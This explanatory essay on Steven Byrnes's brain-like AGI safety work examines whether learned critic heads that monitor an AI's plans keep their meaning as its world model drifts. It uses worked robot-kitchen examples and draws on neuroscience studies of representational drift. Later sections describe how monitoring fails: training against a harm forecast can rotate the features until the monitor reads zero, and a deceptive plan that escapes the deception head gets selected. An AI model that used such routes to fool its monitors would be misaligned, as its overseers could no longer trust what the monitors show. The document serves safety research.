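# Whether a learned predictor of an innate signal keeps its meaning as the world model beneath it changes

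## What a critic head is, and three ways its meaning can change

Brain-like artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn and reason by roughly the same principles as the human brain. A series of fifteen posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes how such a system might work and how it might go wrong. The series first appeared in 2022. Byrnes has since revised all of it, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) lists the main changes. The design is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which means the system learns from rewards and penalties and also learns a model of the world that it uses for planning.

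A critic head is a small part of this design that reads the world model's internal activity and forecasts a single signal, such as pain or a sweet taste. Byrnes calls these heads Thought Assessors, and a complete system would have many of them, each with its own signal. They matter for safety because a person who could not decipher the world model could still look at the heads and see, for example, that the current plan has a high forecast of pain and a low forecast of food. For that to work, the head labelled "pain" has to keep responding to pain while the world model learns new facts, reorganizes old ones, and takes on subjects that nobody anticipated when the head was first trained.

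### A learned world model and a fixed set of signals

In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns its content and a part whose circuits the genome specifies more or less directly. He puts more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, in the first part, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its adjustable connections start at random values, its early outputs are useless to the animal, and it acquires everything it represents within one lifetime. The second part, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It makes a cold animal get goosebumps and a starving one feel hungry, and it produces the innate signals, such as pain, that the heads learn to predict. In an AI, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem as ordinary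 code.

The world model is part of the Learning Subsystem. It represents the agent's situation, the agent's plans and their likely consequences. Its features are the patterns of internal activity that other parts of the system can use as input.

This division creates a wiring problem. A mouse runs from an expanding dark blob overhead because such a blob often means a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn a pattern for these blobs, but the genome cannot specify a connection from that pattern to the running-away circuit, because it isn't settled in advance which neurons will hold the pattern. According to Byrnes, brains have a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem because hardwired reactions need hardwired input. Pain also has a fixed route into the Steering Subsystem. Concepts like debt and soy sauce have no such route, so the fixed circuitry has no access to them unless something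 translates them into signals it can use.

A critic head translates the world model's features into a prediction of an innate signal. A new head has no built-in connection to any idea. It learns to predict the signal from a large supply of features, so all of its meaning comes from that training. Critic heads can therefore work in a system that learns its own concepts, but their meaning is not guaranteed to last.

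Not everyone accepts that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as someone who agrees with him that it does, and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker as likely opponents. If the opponents are right and the cortex has some innate concepts, evolution could have tied some heads to those concepts. That would make the problem smaller in brains, but not in an AI whose world model starts from random weights.

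### One pain head in one episode

In *The short-term predictor* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes describes a head's three connections to the rest of the system. The context supplies the features, the output carries the forecast, and the supervisor supplies the true value a moment later. His example is a golfer who hears "Fore!" and, half a second later, very often gets hit in the face by a ball. After enough repetitions, the golfer flinches at the shout. The learning is supervised, meaning that each true value gives the size and direction of the head's error. An ordinary reward or penalty would indicate only whether something had gone well or badly.

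Byrnes's own toy version of the mechanism strengthens whichever inputs tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the signal does. A version with numbers (invented here for illustration) makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a household robot has a pain signal that runs from 0 to 1, and a pain head that adds up features, each multiplied by a learned weight:

forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

The robot considers lifting a pan off the stove. Three features, "pan", "lifting" and "stove on", are fully active, each with a value of 1. Their weights are 0.10, 0.00 and 0.05, so the forecast is 0.15. This number and the outputs of all the other heads form what Byrnes calls a scorecard. The fixed circuitry uses the scorecard to compute an overall verdict on the plan, which he calls valence. The verdict is positive, so the plan stays active and the arm moves.

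The handle is hot. Sensors that bypass the world model send a pain signal of 0.95 to the fixed circuitry, which passes the value to the head as the true answer. This is a correction, which Byrnes calls an override. The error is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. A standard learning rule changes each weight by the product of the error, the feature's activity and a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.25, each of the three weights rises by 0.20, so the same plan would now produce a forecast of 0.75.

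Every feature active at the time gets equal credit, so "pan" and "lifting" gained as much weight as "stove on", and the forecast for lifting a cold pan rose from 0.10 to 0.50. Painless episodes with cold pans will lower it. Over many episodes with hot and cold pans, nearly all of the weight moves to "stove on", and the head's forecasts become fairly accurate.

Corrections can be rare, though. Between them, the fixed circuitry sends the head's own forecast back to it as the training target, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. While the situation stays the same, the error is zero and the head doesn't change. When the situation changes, the newer forecast becomes the target for the one just before it, so a robot whose forecast climbs as its hand nears the stove will learn to make the high forecast sooner. Machine-learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning. It turns a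 predictor that looks a fraction of a second ahead into one that forecasts the next correction, whenever that comes. For long stretches, though, the head has only its own later outputs to learn from.

Byrnes illustrates how long a mistaken forecast can last with a story from the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified at the top of a twelve-foot ladder for about fifteen minutes, until the fear abruptly vanished. In Byrnes's reading, the fear heads kept producing the same output because their input never changed, until an override from the brainstem ended the fear and retrained them. The story fits the model, but it's one anecdote, and other accounts of exposure therapy could presumably explain it too.

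### A cheap imitation of interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network's internal activity represents. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes favours this research but warns against relying on it for brain-like systems. Some of what such a system learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small heuristics a charismatic salesperson uses. There would also be millions of items to examine, and because the system would keep learning, people would have to keep pausing it to re-examine an "ever-shifting world-model" while a less careful competitor let its own system run.

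Critic heads avoid some of this work, because a head's training signal supplies its label and reading its output takes no analysis. Byrnes suggests that designers could add heads purely for monitoring, perhaps 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary. They could also give each innate drive its own valence head. An operator could then see that a plan was attractive mostly because of, say, the system's curiosity drive, even if the plan was incomprehensible and many steps removed from anything the drive directly rewards. Any reinforcement learner with a critic can have extra critics for people to monitor, even if its design isn't brain-like.

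He calls this "ersatz interpretability", ersatz meaning an inferior imitation. Real interpretability, as he defines it, would let people look at any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing and why. The heads only provide information on a fixed list of questions, and even that information is approximate. A head for eating, for example, responds to thoughts that involve eating, "or at least things that have been previously associated with eating".

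Another limit is that a head's output reflects what past corrections have taught it, which can differ from what the world model represents. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, fully expects that it would produce intense feelings, but he feels roughly neutral about taking it because reading about a drug does not retrain the heads the way taking it would. Similarly, the robot could have learned from a manual that liquid nitrogen destroys skin while its pain head's output stayed near zero. Someone who read only that output would conclude that the system expected no harm.

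Byrnes leaves open whether people can trust the heads in a very capable system. He treats this as essentially the same question as inner alignment, which in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) means agreement between the learned critic and the signal that trained it. He is not reassuring there, because a capable system keeps coming up with ideas unlike any it has had before, and its critic can only match pieces of a new idea to pieces of earlier ideas on which it was corrected.

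Byrnes raises the worry about a changing world model when he discusses heads for abstract matters, such as whether a plan leads to human flourishing, which no sensor detects. He suggests showing the system videos that people have labelled moment by moment, then switching off the labels and freezing the heads at deployment. A frozen head's weights no longer change, although the network beneath it still does. Byrnes immediately doubts the plan, and adds that the system may have to go back to labelled videos from time to time so that the heads can keep up. In the worst case he imagines, the world model drifts until the frozen head "winds up pointing at something totally random and crazy".

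Both passages read the same in his 2024 and 2026 revisions, but his confidence about an earlier step has changed. In 2024 he was "pretty optimistic" that people could train a head for flourishing, and now he finds it "pretty plausible". He doesn't estimate how fast a frozen head would go wrong or how often it would need fresh labels, and he follows the worst case with "I don't know!" His view is a conjecture, though a natural one. The obvious alternative is a co-trained head, which keeps learning as the network does, though more learning is not always an improvement if the signal itself is the wrong thing to predict.

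### Three failures

The frozen head is only one way a head and a label can stop matching. Two others require no change in the world model, and all three can happen in the robot's kitchen.

**Readout drift** is a change in what a head responds to that occurs when the features change and the head's weights don't keep up. Suppose the engineers freeze the pain head once it has learned to rely on the "stove on" feature, and the robot then learns to cook. Its world model now represents heat better, using several new features, such as which burner is lit and how long the pan has stood there. The old "stove on" feature becomes active whenever a meal is being prepared. The frozen head still applies its large weight to that feature, so it has become useless for predicting pain. It forecasts pain when the robot considers making a salad, and none when the robot considers picking up a pan that is still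 hot after dinner.

In this case the features still contain the information, so a newly trained head could find it. If the new learning had removed the information, which is called erasure, a new head could not recover it and a different repair would be needed.

Byrnes also discusses a more drastic kind of change, the ontological crisis, in which part of the world model needs rebuilding on a new foundation. His human example is a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then stops believing that heaven exists. His AI example is a system with the goal of doing what its user wants. It first represents the user as a single rational agent, then learns that people have contradictory wishes and brains made of neurons. Even a person with full access to both versions of the world model might not know how to reinterpret "what the user wants" correctly. Nobody would know when to look for the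 crisis either, because it could come after the system had worked without fault for seven years.

**Reliance on a correlate** can be present from the start. A correlate usually accompanies the signal and can predict it, but is not the signal itself. "Stove on" was always one. In a kitchen where pans only got hot on the stove, a head that tracked the stove and a head that tracked the heat of the handle would have made the same forecasts and received the same corrections. When somebody takes a pan out of the oven, the forecast is close to zero and the robot burns its hand, although no feature has moved and no weight has gone stale. *The technical alignment problem* makes the general point that many different critics fit the same history of rewards and differ only in situations outside that history. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce the same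 record. A head can also only give weight to features that exist, so if the world model has no feature for the heat of a handle, the head has to rely on a correlate.

Corrections can repair this failure if some arrive when the correlate or the signal occurs without the other. An oven burn raises the weights of the active features but leaves the weight on "stove on" unchanged, because that feature is inactive. If one of the active features represents the heat of the handle, the forecast will be too high the next time there is a hot pan on the stove. The error is then negative, so the weight on "stove on" falls. Over many burns of both kinds, the weight shifts from "stove on" to the feature for the handle's heat.

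**A gap between the signal and the intended referent** remains no matter how often the head is corrected. The intended referent is what people think the head predicts. The head is trained on the pain signal, which is activity from sensors in the robot's hand. If people read the head as a forecast of damage to the hand, they will usually be right, but a hand with a dead sensor can burn without any signal. Reading it as "this plan hurts someone" is much less accurate. If the robot plans to pass the hot pan to a child, the pan will not activate the robot's own pain sensors. The head will correctly forecast no signal, and a person watching the display will see a harmless plan. Further training would only reinforce this forecast, because the fixed circuitry has nothing to correct.

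Byrnes calls a mismatch between head and signal a failure of inner alignment, and a mismatch between the signal and what the designers wanted a failure of outer alignment. Drift and reliance on a correlate are both inner alignment failures, but they need separate names here because they have different causes and would show up in different experiments. An experimenter can test for drift by presenting the same situations before and after the world model changes, and for reliance on a correlate by breaking its usual pairing with the signal while leaving the world model unchanged.

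The boundary between inner and outer is also less firm than the kitchen example suggests. Byrnes points out that it can break down when a signal depends on what the system is thinking as well as on what happens to it. Fixed circuitry that receives the outputs of many heads may compute one head's correction partly from another head's forecast, so an error in one head could affect the training of others. This is less of a problem for a pain signal that comes straight from a sensor than it could be for a signal for fear or amusement.

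### What anyone has been able to test

Nobody has tested the full design, because nobody has built it. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on model-based reinforcement learning, and repeats this in *My AGI safety research*, his 2025 review. He says he has worked through the prediction circuit only in his mind and has not simulated it. He also says he has no very solid evidence for or against the anatomy he assigns to the heads. His account may be "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature", as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it, but it doesn't test how a head behaves when its inputs change.

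The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from systems that share some part of the design. Brains have innate signals and learned predictors of them, but experimenters can rarely see what inputs a predictor uses. Researchers can inspect artificial networks, but few have anything like a Steering Subsystem, and the usual stand-in for a critic head is a probe. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect one property. They often score it by its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation of the two classes. When the network changes, they can try realignment, fitting a map from the new features back to the old ones so that the old probe works again without new labels.

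A probe resembles a frozen monitoring head quite closely. It's a poorer model of a head like the robot's, which is corrected throughout its life and whose forecasts influence which plans the robot pursues, and therefore which corrections the head gets. A robot with a high pain forecast for cold pans may stop picking them up and never learn that they don't hurt.

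## How a head loses its meaning when its input features move

A critic head's only input is the world model's features. Its weights determine how much each feature counts towards the forecast, so if a feature comes to represent something else, the forecast changes even though the weights haven't.

Features move during ordinary learning, even when a network keeps its skills. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained artificial networks on a series of tasks and repeatedly retested them on the same items from the first task. One network classified images, and the other, a recurrent network (its activity feeds back into itself), learned 18 simple cognitive tasks. With experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for new ones, both networks kept doing the old tasks well. But the activity that the old items produced moved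 further from its original pattern with each new task. In the recurrent network, the correlation between the original pattern and the one 17 tasks later was only 0.59. Neuroscientists, who have recorded similar changes in animals' brains, call this representational drift. The layers that produced the networks' answers could adjust to the changes because replay kept retraining them, but a frozen head gets no retraining.

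### When a frozen head still works

A linear head computes its forecast v from a list of features f and a list of weights w:

v = w·f

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up, as in the robot's pain head. Now suppose the world model goes on learning, so that the same situation produces a new list of features, f′. In the simplest case, each new feature is a fixed mixture of the old ones plus a constant:

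f′ = Af + b

The matrix A holds the mixing proportions and b holds the constants. The frozen head still applies w, so its forecast for that situation changes by

w·(f′ − f)

The head is unaffected only where this quantity is zero, but the features can still move a long way if they move at right angles to w. With 1,000 features, there are 999 independent directions at right angles to w. If the features move in a random direction, typically only about 3% of the distance (1 divided by the square root of 1,000) lies along w.

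Some theories of drift in the brain rely on this. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes proposals in which activity drifts within a "null coding space", the set of directions that a readout ignores. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) makes the same distinction in simulated recurrent networks. The simulations alter the weights that turn a few underlying variables into the activity of many neurons. They compare strong drift at right angles to the encoding directions (strength 0.8) with weak drift along them (strength 0.1). The strong drift changed individual neurons a great deal but only rescaled the underlying dynamics.

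These results make it less surprising that a readout can survive a lot of change. But they give little reassurance about a frozen pain head, because nothing in the world model's training confines changes in the features to directions that don't affect the head's output. A robot that spends a month learning to cook is learning about heat and blades, and its pain head puts most of its weight on features that represent them.

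Even when the frozen head fails, a corrected head may exist. If A is invertible, meaning that the old features can be worked out from the new ones, then f = A⁻¹(f′ − b). Substituting this into v = w·f gives a head that reads the new features and makes exactly the old forecasts:

v = w′·f′ + c′, where w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and c′ = −w′·b

The new weights are the inverse transpose of A applied to the old weights (transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns), and c′ is an offset that cancels the constants. Engineers wouldn't know A in advance, but they could estimate it through realignment, which runs the same situations through an old copy of the world model and the current one. This requires no new injuries, but someone must have kept the old copy, or at least a record of its features, and there must be enough situations to determine all the mixing proportions.

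### A rotation of 60 degrees

A two-feature world model can show how badly a frozen head can go wrong. The first feature is active when something sharp touches the robot's hand. The second is active for a harmless cue, such as an oven timer's beep. The pain head has learned the weights w = (1, 0), so it predicts 1 for sharp contact and 0 for the beep.

Further learning then rotates the features clockwise by 60 degrees. The new first feature is 0.5 times the old first feature plus 0.87 times the old second one. The new second feature is −0.87 times the old first feature plus 0.5 times the old second one.

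| Situation | Old features | New features | Frozen head (1, 0) | Refitted head (0.5, −0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp contact | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless cue | (0, 1) | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0 |

An alarm set to go off at 0.6 would sound whenever the timer beeped and never when a blade touched the hand. The forecast for the cue exceeds the forecast for sharp contact once the rotation passes 45 degrees. Refitting the head restores the original values. It gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for sharp contact and 0 for the cue, because the two terms cancel.

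A rotation leaves all distances and angles between situations unchanged, so the world model can predict and plan exactly as well as before, and tests of its skill would not show that the head had failed. Rotations also have some support as a model of real drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a proposal by Qin and colleagues that noisy learning, in a network with many equally good solutions, produces coordinated rotations that preserve the structure of the population's activity. In Si and Qin's image classifiers, the similarities between items were much more stable than the items' activity patterns, which is consistent with rotation but also with some other changes.

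Sixty degrees of movement is also plausible. The correlation of 0.59 in the recurrent network corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees between the two patterns, after subtracting their means. We don't know how much of that movement would fall along any particular head's weights.

### When no refitting can help

Suppose instead that the world model merges its two features into one that responds equally to sharp contact and to the beep. Both situations now produce identical features, so no set of weights can give them different forecasts. In this case, called erasure, the head's forecast depended on a difference between situations that the matrix A sends to zero.

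Losing a distinction that the head never used does not harm it. For example, if the robot stops distinguishing between the beeps of two timers, A is no longer invertible, but a correct pain head still exists.

Many changes to the features fall between rotation and erasure. If the new features shrink the difference between contact and cue to a hundredth of its former size, a refitted head needs weights a hundred times larger, and these magnify any noise in the features by the same factor. The information is still present, but the head may be too noisy to use. The features may also keep the information in a form that no linear head can extract. So when a probe fails on a retrained network, a successful refit shows that the cause was readout drift, but a failed linear refit doesn't prove erasure.

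### How often corrections have to arrive

A head that continues to learn can still lose its meaning if its updates are too far apart. Suppose that the robot's pain head learns only when the pain signal occurs, and the robot injures itself once in 30 days, or 720 hours. If the features rotate by 0.1 degrees an hour, they rotate by 72 degrees between updates.

If every hourly step goes in the same direction, the features have turned 72 degrees by the next injury, and the head forecasts 0.31 for sharp contact and 0.95 for the beep. If each step is equally likely to go clockwise or anticlockwise, most of the steps cancel out. The typical rotation then grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives 0.1 × √720, or about 2.7 degrees. The head would still forecast almost exactly 1 for sharp contact and about 0.05 for the beep.

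Steady drift and the random walk change the features at the same speed from one hour to the next, but a head can go much longer without correction under the random walk. If 30 degrees of rotation is tolerable, steady drift reaches that limit in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. A random walk typically takes 90,000 hours, or about ten years. An hourly or daily drift rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a head needs correcting unless someone also measures how the drift adds up over long gaps.

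Learning that has a direction, such as a month of cooking, is presumably closer to the steady case. In Si and Qin's networks, similarity fell smoothly with the number of intervening tasks, which would fit either case. Real drift may resemble neither. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) found that recordings from mouse cortex did not fit a Gaussian random walk and mixed gradual changes with sudden jumps.

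Another disadvantage of rare signals is that each correction repairs so little. Suppose that after 72 degrees of steady drift, the next injury completely corrects the head's forecast for sharp contact, from 0.31 to 1. The standard learning rule changes the weights only along the pattern of features that was active at the time. The pattern for the beep is at right angles to that one, so the forecast for the beep stays at 0.95. To lower it, the head needs a correction when the timer beeps and nothing hurts, and a head that learns only from pain never gets one. A realistic head has many more weights, and if 1,000 features have moved independently, a single injury supplies one equation for 1,000 unknowns.

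The signals people most want to forecast, such as serious injury, are also the ones a well-designed system will experience least. A robot that is good at avoiding injury therefore gets few corrections to its pain head. Designers could add corrections artificially, as Byrnes would with labelled videos, but these would have to cover the directions in which the features had moved.

Another option is to track the drift without labels. Micou and O'Leary simulated an adaptive decoder that starts with a description of how each neuron responds and updates it every day using only the correlations between neurons. It stayed accurate long after a fixed readout had fallen to chance. Large populations helped, and so did sudden changes in a few neurons, which are easier to tell apart from noise than small changes in all of them. But each day's estimate starts from the previous day's, so errors can compound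 until this decoder fails too. The decoder is an idealized best case, and the paper does not claim that the brain works this way.

It also has a limitation that matters for the rotation example. In Micou and O'Leary's model, neurons respond to directions, and correlations show how far apart two neurons' preferred directions are but not where either of them points. Micou and O'Leary address this by assuming that each neuron's preferred direction drifts independently from where it was the day before. If all the preferred directions rotated together, the correlations would not change, so the decoder would not correct for the rotation. More generally, a change in activity can come from the world instead of the code. If two features begin to occur together more often, the robot may have reorganized its world model, or it may have moved to a different kitchen.

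### When a head's output becomes its own target

Byrnes's proposed long-term predictor also learns between corrections, without labels. It is an ordinary short-term predictor with a switch attached. In his main example, the head controls digestive enzymes. Fixed circuitry usually leaves the switch in defer-to-predictor mode and produces whatever amount of enzyme the head suggests. The circuitry overrides the head if food arrives and there are too few enzymes, or if enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come. The second rule lets the head learn from something that fails to happen, which the pain head in the previous example could not do.

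While the circuitry defers, the head's next output is the target for its current one, so the error is

error = v(next) − v(now)

This is zero until the context changes. Learning from the newer output normally helps, because a forecast made with newer information should be better. It can also work over long periods. The idea of getting lunch is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single meal can teach the head to respond ten minutes early. But long-range forecasts come to depend on a few abstract features like this. In Si and Qin's image networks, the later layers, which hold the more task-specific features, drifted faster than the early ones.

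Drift can go undetected in this arrangement because the head's error measures only whether successive outputs agree. Suppose ten features represent sharp contact, each contributing 0.1 to the forecast, and the world model replaces them one at a time with new features on which the head has no weight. After the first replacement, the forecast is 0.9. The circuitry defers to that forecast, so 0.9 becomes the head's target. After ten replacements, the forecast is 0, and the head has never received an error that would restore the missing part.

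Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, simulated a readout that also retrains on its own output, but with a different learning rule that let it compensate for gradual change without an outside error signal. The rule is Hebbian, meaning that it strengthens the connection from any input that is active when the readout is active. It is also homeostatic, so it acts when the readout's activity departs from its usual level. In the example with ten features, the nine that remain would still activate the readout, and the rule would recruit the replacement because it was active at the same moment. The simulation gave one input neuron at a time a new response, 200 times in all, enough to replace the whole population of 100 neurons twice. The rule depends on redundancy, because enough of the old inputs must still be working to identify the new ones. Byrnes's switch alone doesn't do this,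 since it recruits no new inputs when the error is zero, but designers could presumably add such a rule.

Rule and O'Leary also tried a simpler remedy. They adjusted the readout's sensitivity and threshold to keep its firing rate and variability normal, without retraining its connections. This worked for small amounts of drift, but once no trace of the original code remained, the readout became tuned to a new, random location on the simulated track. With fixed weights and no adjustment, it had gone quiet instead. Someone watching a display of critic heads would notice a quiet head much more easily than one that had become tuned to something else, so rescaling a fading head to keep its average output normal could hide the change.

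Defer-to-predictor mode can also spread an error to situations whose features haven't moved. Suppose the robot bakes bread every day in a repeating cycle of three moments: it kneads the dough, the timer beeps, and it takes the bread out with a glove. Kneading and taking the bread out have their own features and a forecast of 0. After the 60-degree rotation, the beep has a forecast of 0.87. Nothing hurts, so the circuitry defers throughout. Kneading comes just before the beep, so its forecast rises towards 0.87. The beep comes just before taking the bread out, so its forecast falls towards 0. If the learning rate is small, all three forecasts end up close to 0.29, the average of their starting values.

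At that point every forecast agrees with the next one, so learning stops. The head permanently forecasts a little pain in a safe kitchen. The worst of the original error is gone, but people could no longer find its source by looking for a single moment with a strange forecast. An override that repeatedly set the forecast at any one of the three moments to 0 would eventually lower the other two.

The result depends on a design choice that Byrnes treats as fairly unimportant. Textbook reinforcement learning counts an uneventful moment as a reward of zero and adds this to a slightly reduced copy of the next forecast, a reduction known as time discounting. In the baking example, all three false forecasts would then shrink to nothing. Byrnes's switch instead treats the uneventful moment as providing no information. He thinks the switch describes brains better, partly because people don't remember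 a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. He leaves time discounting out of his model for simplicity, though he allows that brains may use it. Discounting could be worth including in a monitoring head, but it would also weaken accurate forecasts of distant harm.

### Reactions that confirm themselves

For some signals, the head's output can cause what it forecasts. Byrnes gives the example of someone about to have a painful procedure who expects physiological arousal, such as a racing heart. The fixed circuitry receives nothing that contradicts the forecast, so it follows it and the heart races. Similarly, a person whose heart pounds at the thought of spiders can encounter any number of harmless garden spiders and still react the same way, because nothing in the brain signals that the reaction is unwarranted. Byrnes connects this with "trapped priors",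 expectations strong enough to shape the experience that should have corrected them. He thinks the reaction may survive thousands of encounters and give way only to carefully arranged exposure therapy.

Drift could set such a trap without any frightening event. Suppose an arousal head's input features rotate, so that it now outputs 0.87 for the timer's beep. The circuitry defers to the head, so the beep causes arousal of 0.87 and the forecast is perfectly accurate. An engineer who compared the head's forecasts with the recorded signal would find no error. To find the problem, the engineer would have to compare the forecasts with something the head can't influence, such as the force on the robot's hand.

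A head that predicts pain is less vulnerable to this problem when the pain signal comes straight from a sensor, because a forecast can't make the sensor fire. The head can still keep making a false forecast if the agent avoids the situations that would correct it, as with the robot that stopped picking up cold pans.

Switching off learning whenever there is no independent evidence avoids both the spreading and the self-confirmation. Byrnes suspects that the human brain does this for one part of compassion. In his account, a predictor for the presence of another person learns only while innate detectors respond to things like faces, voices or touch. At other times it still reacts to thoughts of people, but its learning rate is zero, so thinking about absent friends doesn't teach it that nobody is there. However, the predictor is then frozen until the next correction, and the features can move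 in the meantime. That gap is short for someone who meets people every day, while for the pain head, with one injury a month, switching off learning would bring back the 72 degrees.

### Features that did not exist when the head was trained

A world model that enters a new domain may acquire new features and leave the old ones exactly where they were. The head's input then has two parts, the old features f and the new features g, and its forecast becomes

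v = w·f + u·g

Training has shaped w, but u still has its starting values. If these are zero, anything that only the new features represent has no effect on the head's output. Suppose the robot starts work in a garage and learns to recognize live electrical cables. Its forecasts about pans and blades remain correct, but its forecast for touching a cable is 0 until its first shock.

Random starting weights would make the head's response to new features arbitrary. If 400 new features are active at once, each with a random weight of plus or minus 0.05, their combined effect typically has a size of about 1 (0.05 × √400), which is as large as the forecast when injury is certain. The effect is equally likely to be negative, in which case it could cancel a correct warning from the old features.

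Realignment cannot help here, because the old features could not represent a cable. The frozen head has not drifted, since it still gives the right answer in every situation it was trained on. The missing weight has to come from new corrections or from features shared by the old and new domains. If thinking about the cable also activates an existing feature for injury, the head may respond correctly at once. Defer-to-predictor mode can also help, because a new feature that regularly precedes a situation with a high forecast will acquire some of that forecast without anyone getting hurt.

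Artificial networks often represent a new concept as a new combination of existing features. The head then applies its old weights to a combination on which it has never been corrected. Its forecast depends on how much the new combination overlaps with patterns it learned earlier. This can work very well or go badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the equation alone.

Byrnes discusses the same uncertainty for the valence head, whose forecast determines how attractive a plan is. A powerful system may meet a situation that fits some associations of a concept it values but conflicts with others. Byrnes can imagine the system then forming a preference more or less at random, or disliking every option and doing nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start at neutral valence, which would leave it indifferent to something it used to care about. In the notation above,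 that is a change from a trained w to an untrained u. He says the outcome depends on the code, and he has no estimate of how likely each case is.

### Heads that shape the features they read

A head can also help train the network beneath it. When the head's forecast is wrong, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the head's weights in proportion to the error times the features. If the designers let the gradient pass through the head into the network, training also moves the features in proportion to the error times the head's weights.

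In the rotated example, sharp contact has the features (0.5, −0.87), and the head (1, 0) forecasts 0.5 when the true value is 1. With a rate of 0.25, the gradient moves the first feature by 0.25 × 0.5 × 1, from 0.5 to about 0.63. The head's forecast rises by the same amount although its weights haven't changed, because the features have moved back towards them. Training the features through the head also pushes the network to preserve the distinction between contact and cue. With a read-only head, the distinction survives only if the world model needs it for something else, so it is more likely to be erased. Rare signals are still a problem when the head shapes the features, because a head that gets one correction a month can move them only once a month.

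In Byrnes's design, the world model learns from its own prediction errors and not from the errors of the heads. He wants this separation because training that aims to lower a head's output, instead of making it accurate, could change the features the head reads. If designers penalized the robot for a high forecast of harm and let the gradient of the penalty reach its features, training could reduce the penalty by rotating the features for sharp contact until they were at right angles to w. This readout drift would bring the forecast to 0 while leaving the robot's representation of sharp contact as good as before.

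Keeping the heads read-only blocks this direct route, but Byrnes acknowledges an indirect one. If the world model already contains one deceptive plan that triggers a deception head and another that happens not to, the system will tend to repeat the one that escapes the penalty. This happens through selection among plans, without the features moving.

Designers could try to get the stability without the shaping by holding familiar features in place. Si and Qin tested a version of this by penalizing changes to the first task's representation during replay. A stronger penalty reduced drift and preserved performance on the first task, but the networks became worse at learning new tasks. A different method, which anchors the network weights that matter most for old tasks, almost froze the features, and the network performed poorly on later tasks. Si and Qin note that the penalty may have restricted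 learning for reasons other than the reduced drift, and that there might be a way to suppress drift with less harm to learning.

Holding only w·f constant for familiar situations looks like a good candidate, because it constrains one direction per head and lets the features change in all the others. With a handful of heads, this would probably restrict the world model very little. But Byrnes suggests 30,000 monitoring heads. If the world model had 10,000 features and the heads' weights pointed in enough different directions, fixing every head's forecast would fix every feature, and the representation of familiar situations could no longer change.

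## Why an accurate head can still track the wrong thing

Freezing the features would prevent readout drift, but it wouldn't determine what a head responds to. Each correction gives the pain head one target number. Usually, many combinations of features add up to that number and so produce no error, but only some of them match what people take the label to mean.

### Many heads fit the same corrections

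In a kitchen where pans only get hot on the stove, the features "stove on" and "hot handle" are both active in every burn. If pain has a value of 1, a head with weights of 1 and 0 on these features forecasts every burn correctly, and so do heads with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. Since all four have zero error, training on more of these burns won't change their weights. Their forecasts differ only when someone takes a hot pan out of the oven with the stove off. They then forecast 0, 0.5, 1 and −2, respectively.

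A realistic head has far more freedom. If it has 1,000 features but its corrections cover only 50 independent patterns of activity, its weights can change in 950 independent directions without altering any forecast for the recorded cases. More varied corrections reduce this freedom, but only for differences that have come up. In the remaining directions, the weights depend on where they started, which features came first, and how active each feature was.

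### The first good predictor keeps the credit

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals divide credit among several cues, such as a light and a tone that both come before a shock. In a simplified form, the weight of each cue that is present changes by

Δw = α(λ − Σw)

where λ is the strength of the shock, Σw is the sum of the weights of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate. All the cues share one error, so a perfectly reliable cue learns nothing if the others already account for the shock. The robot's pain head follows the same rule whenever its active features each have a value of 1.

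Suppose the world model starts with a feature for "stove on" but none for a hot handle. With α = 0.25 and a pain signal of 1, the weight on "stove on" rises to 0.25 after one burn, 0.44 after two and 0.99 after sixteen. The robot then gets an infrared camera, and its world model learns a feature for "hot handle". Every later stove burn activates both features, but the forecast is already 0.99. The remaining error of 0.01 is split equally between the two weights, so stove burns can never raise the weight on "hot handle" above 0.005.

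The outcome depends on which feature came first:

| Order of learning | Weight on "stove on" | Weight on "hot handle" | Forecast for a stove burn | Forecast for a hot pan from the oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stove on" first | about 1 | about 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Hot handle" first | about 0 | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |

Strongly active features also contribute more to the forecast. In the robot's head, a weight changes in proportion to its feature's activity, and the forecast multiplies the weight by that activity again. If both weights start at zero, and "stove on" has an activity of 1 while "hot handle" has 0.2, "stove on" contributes about 96% of the final forecast.

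Byrnes describes the same effect in brains and calls it "finders keepers". Once a head can predict its signal, the error goes away, so the first good predictor stays even if others are equally good. He thinks this is related to blocking, an effect psychologists have studied in animals. He adds that a better predictor will still displace the old one.

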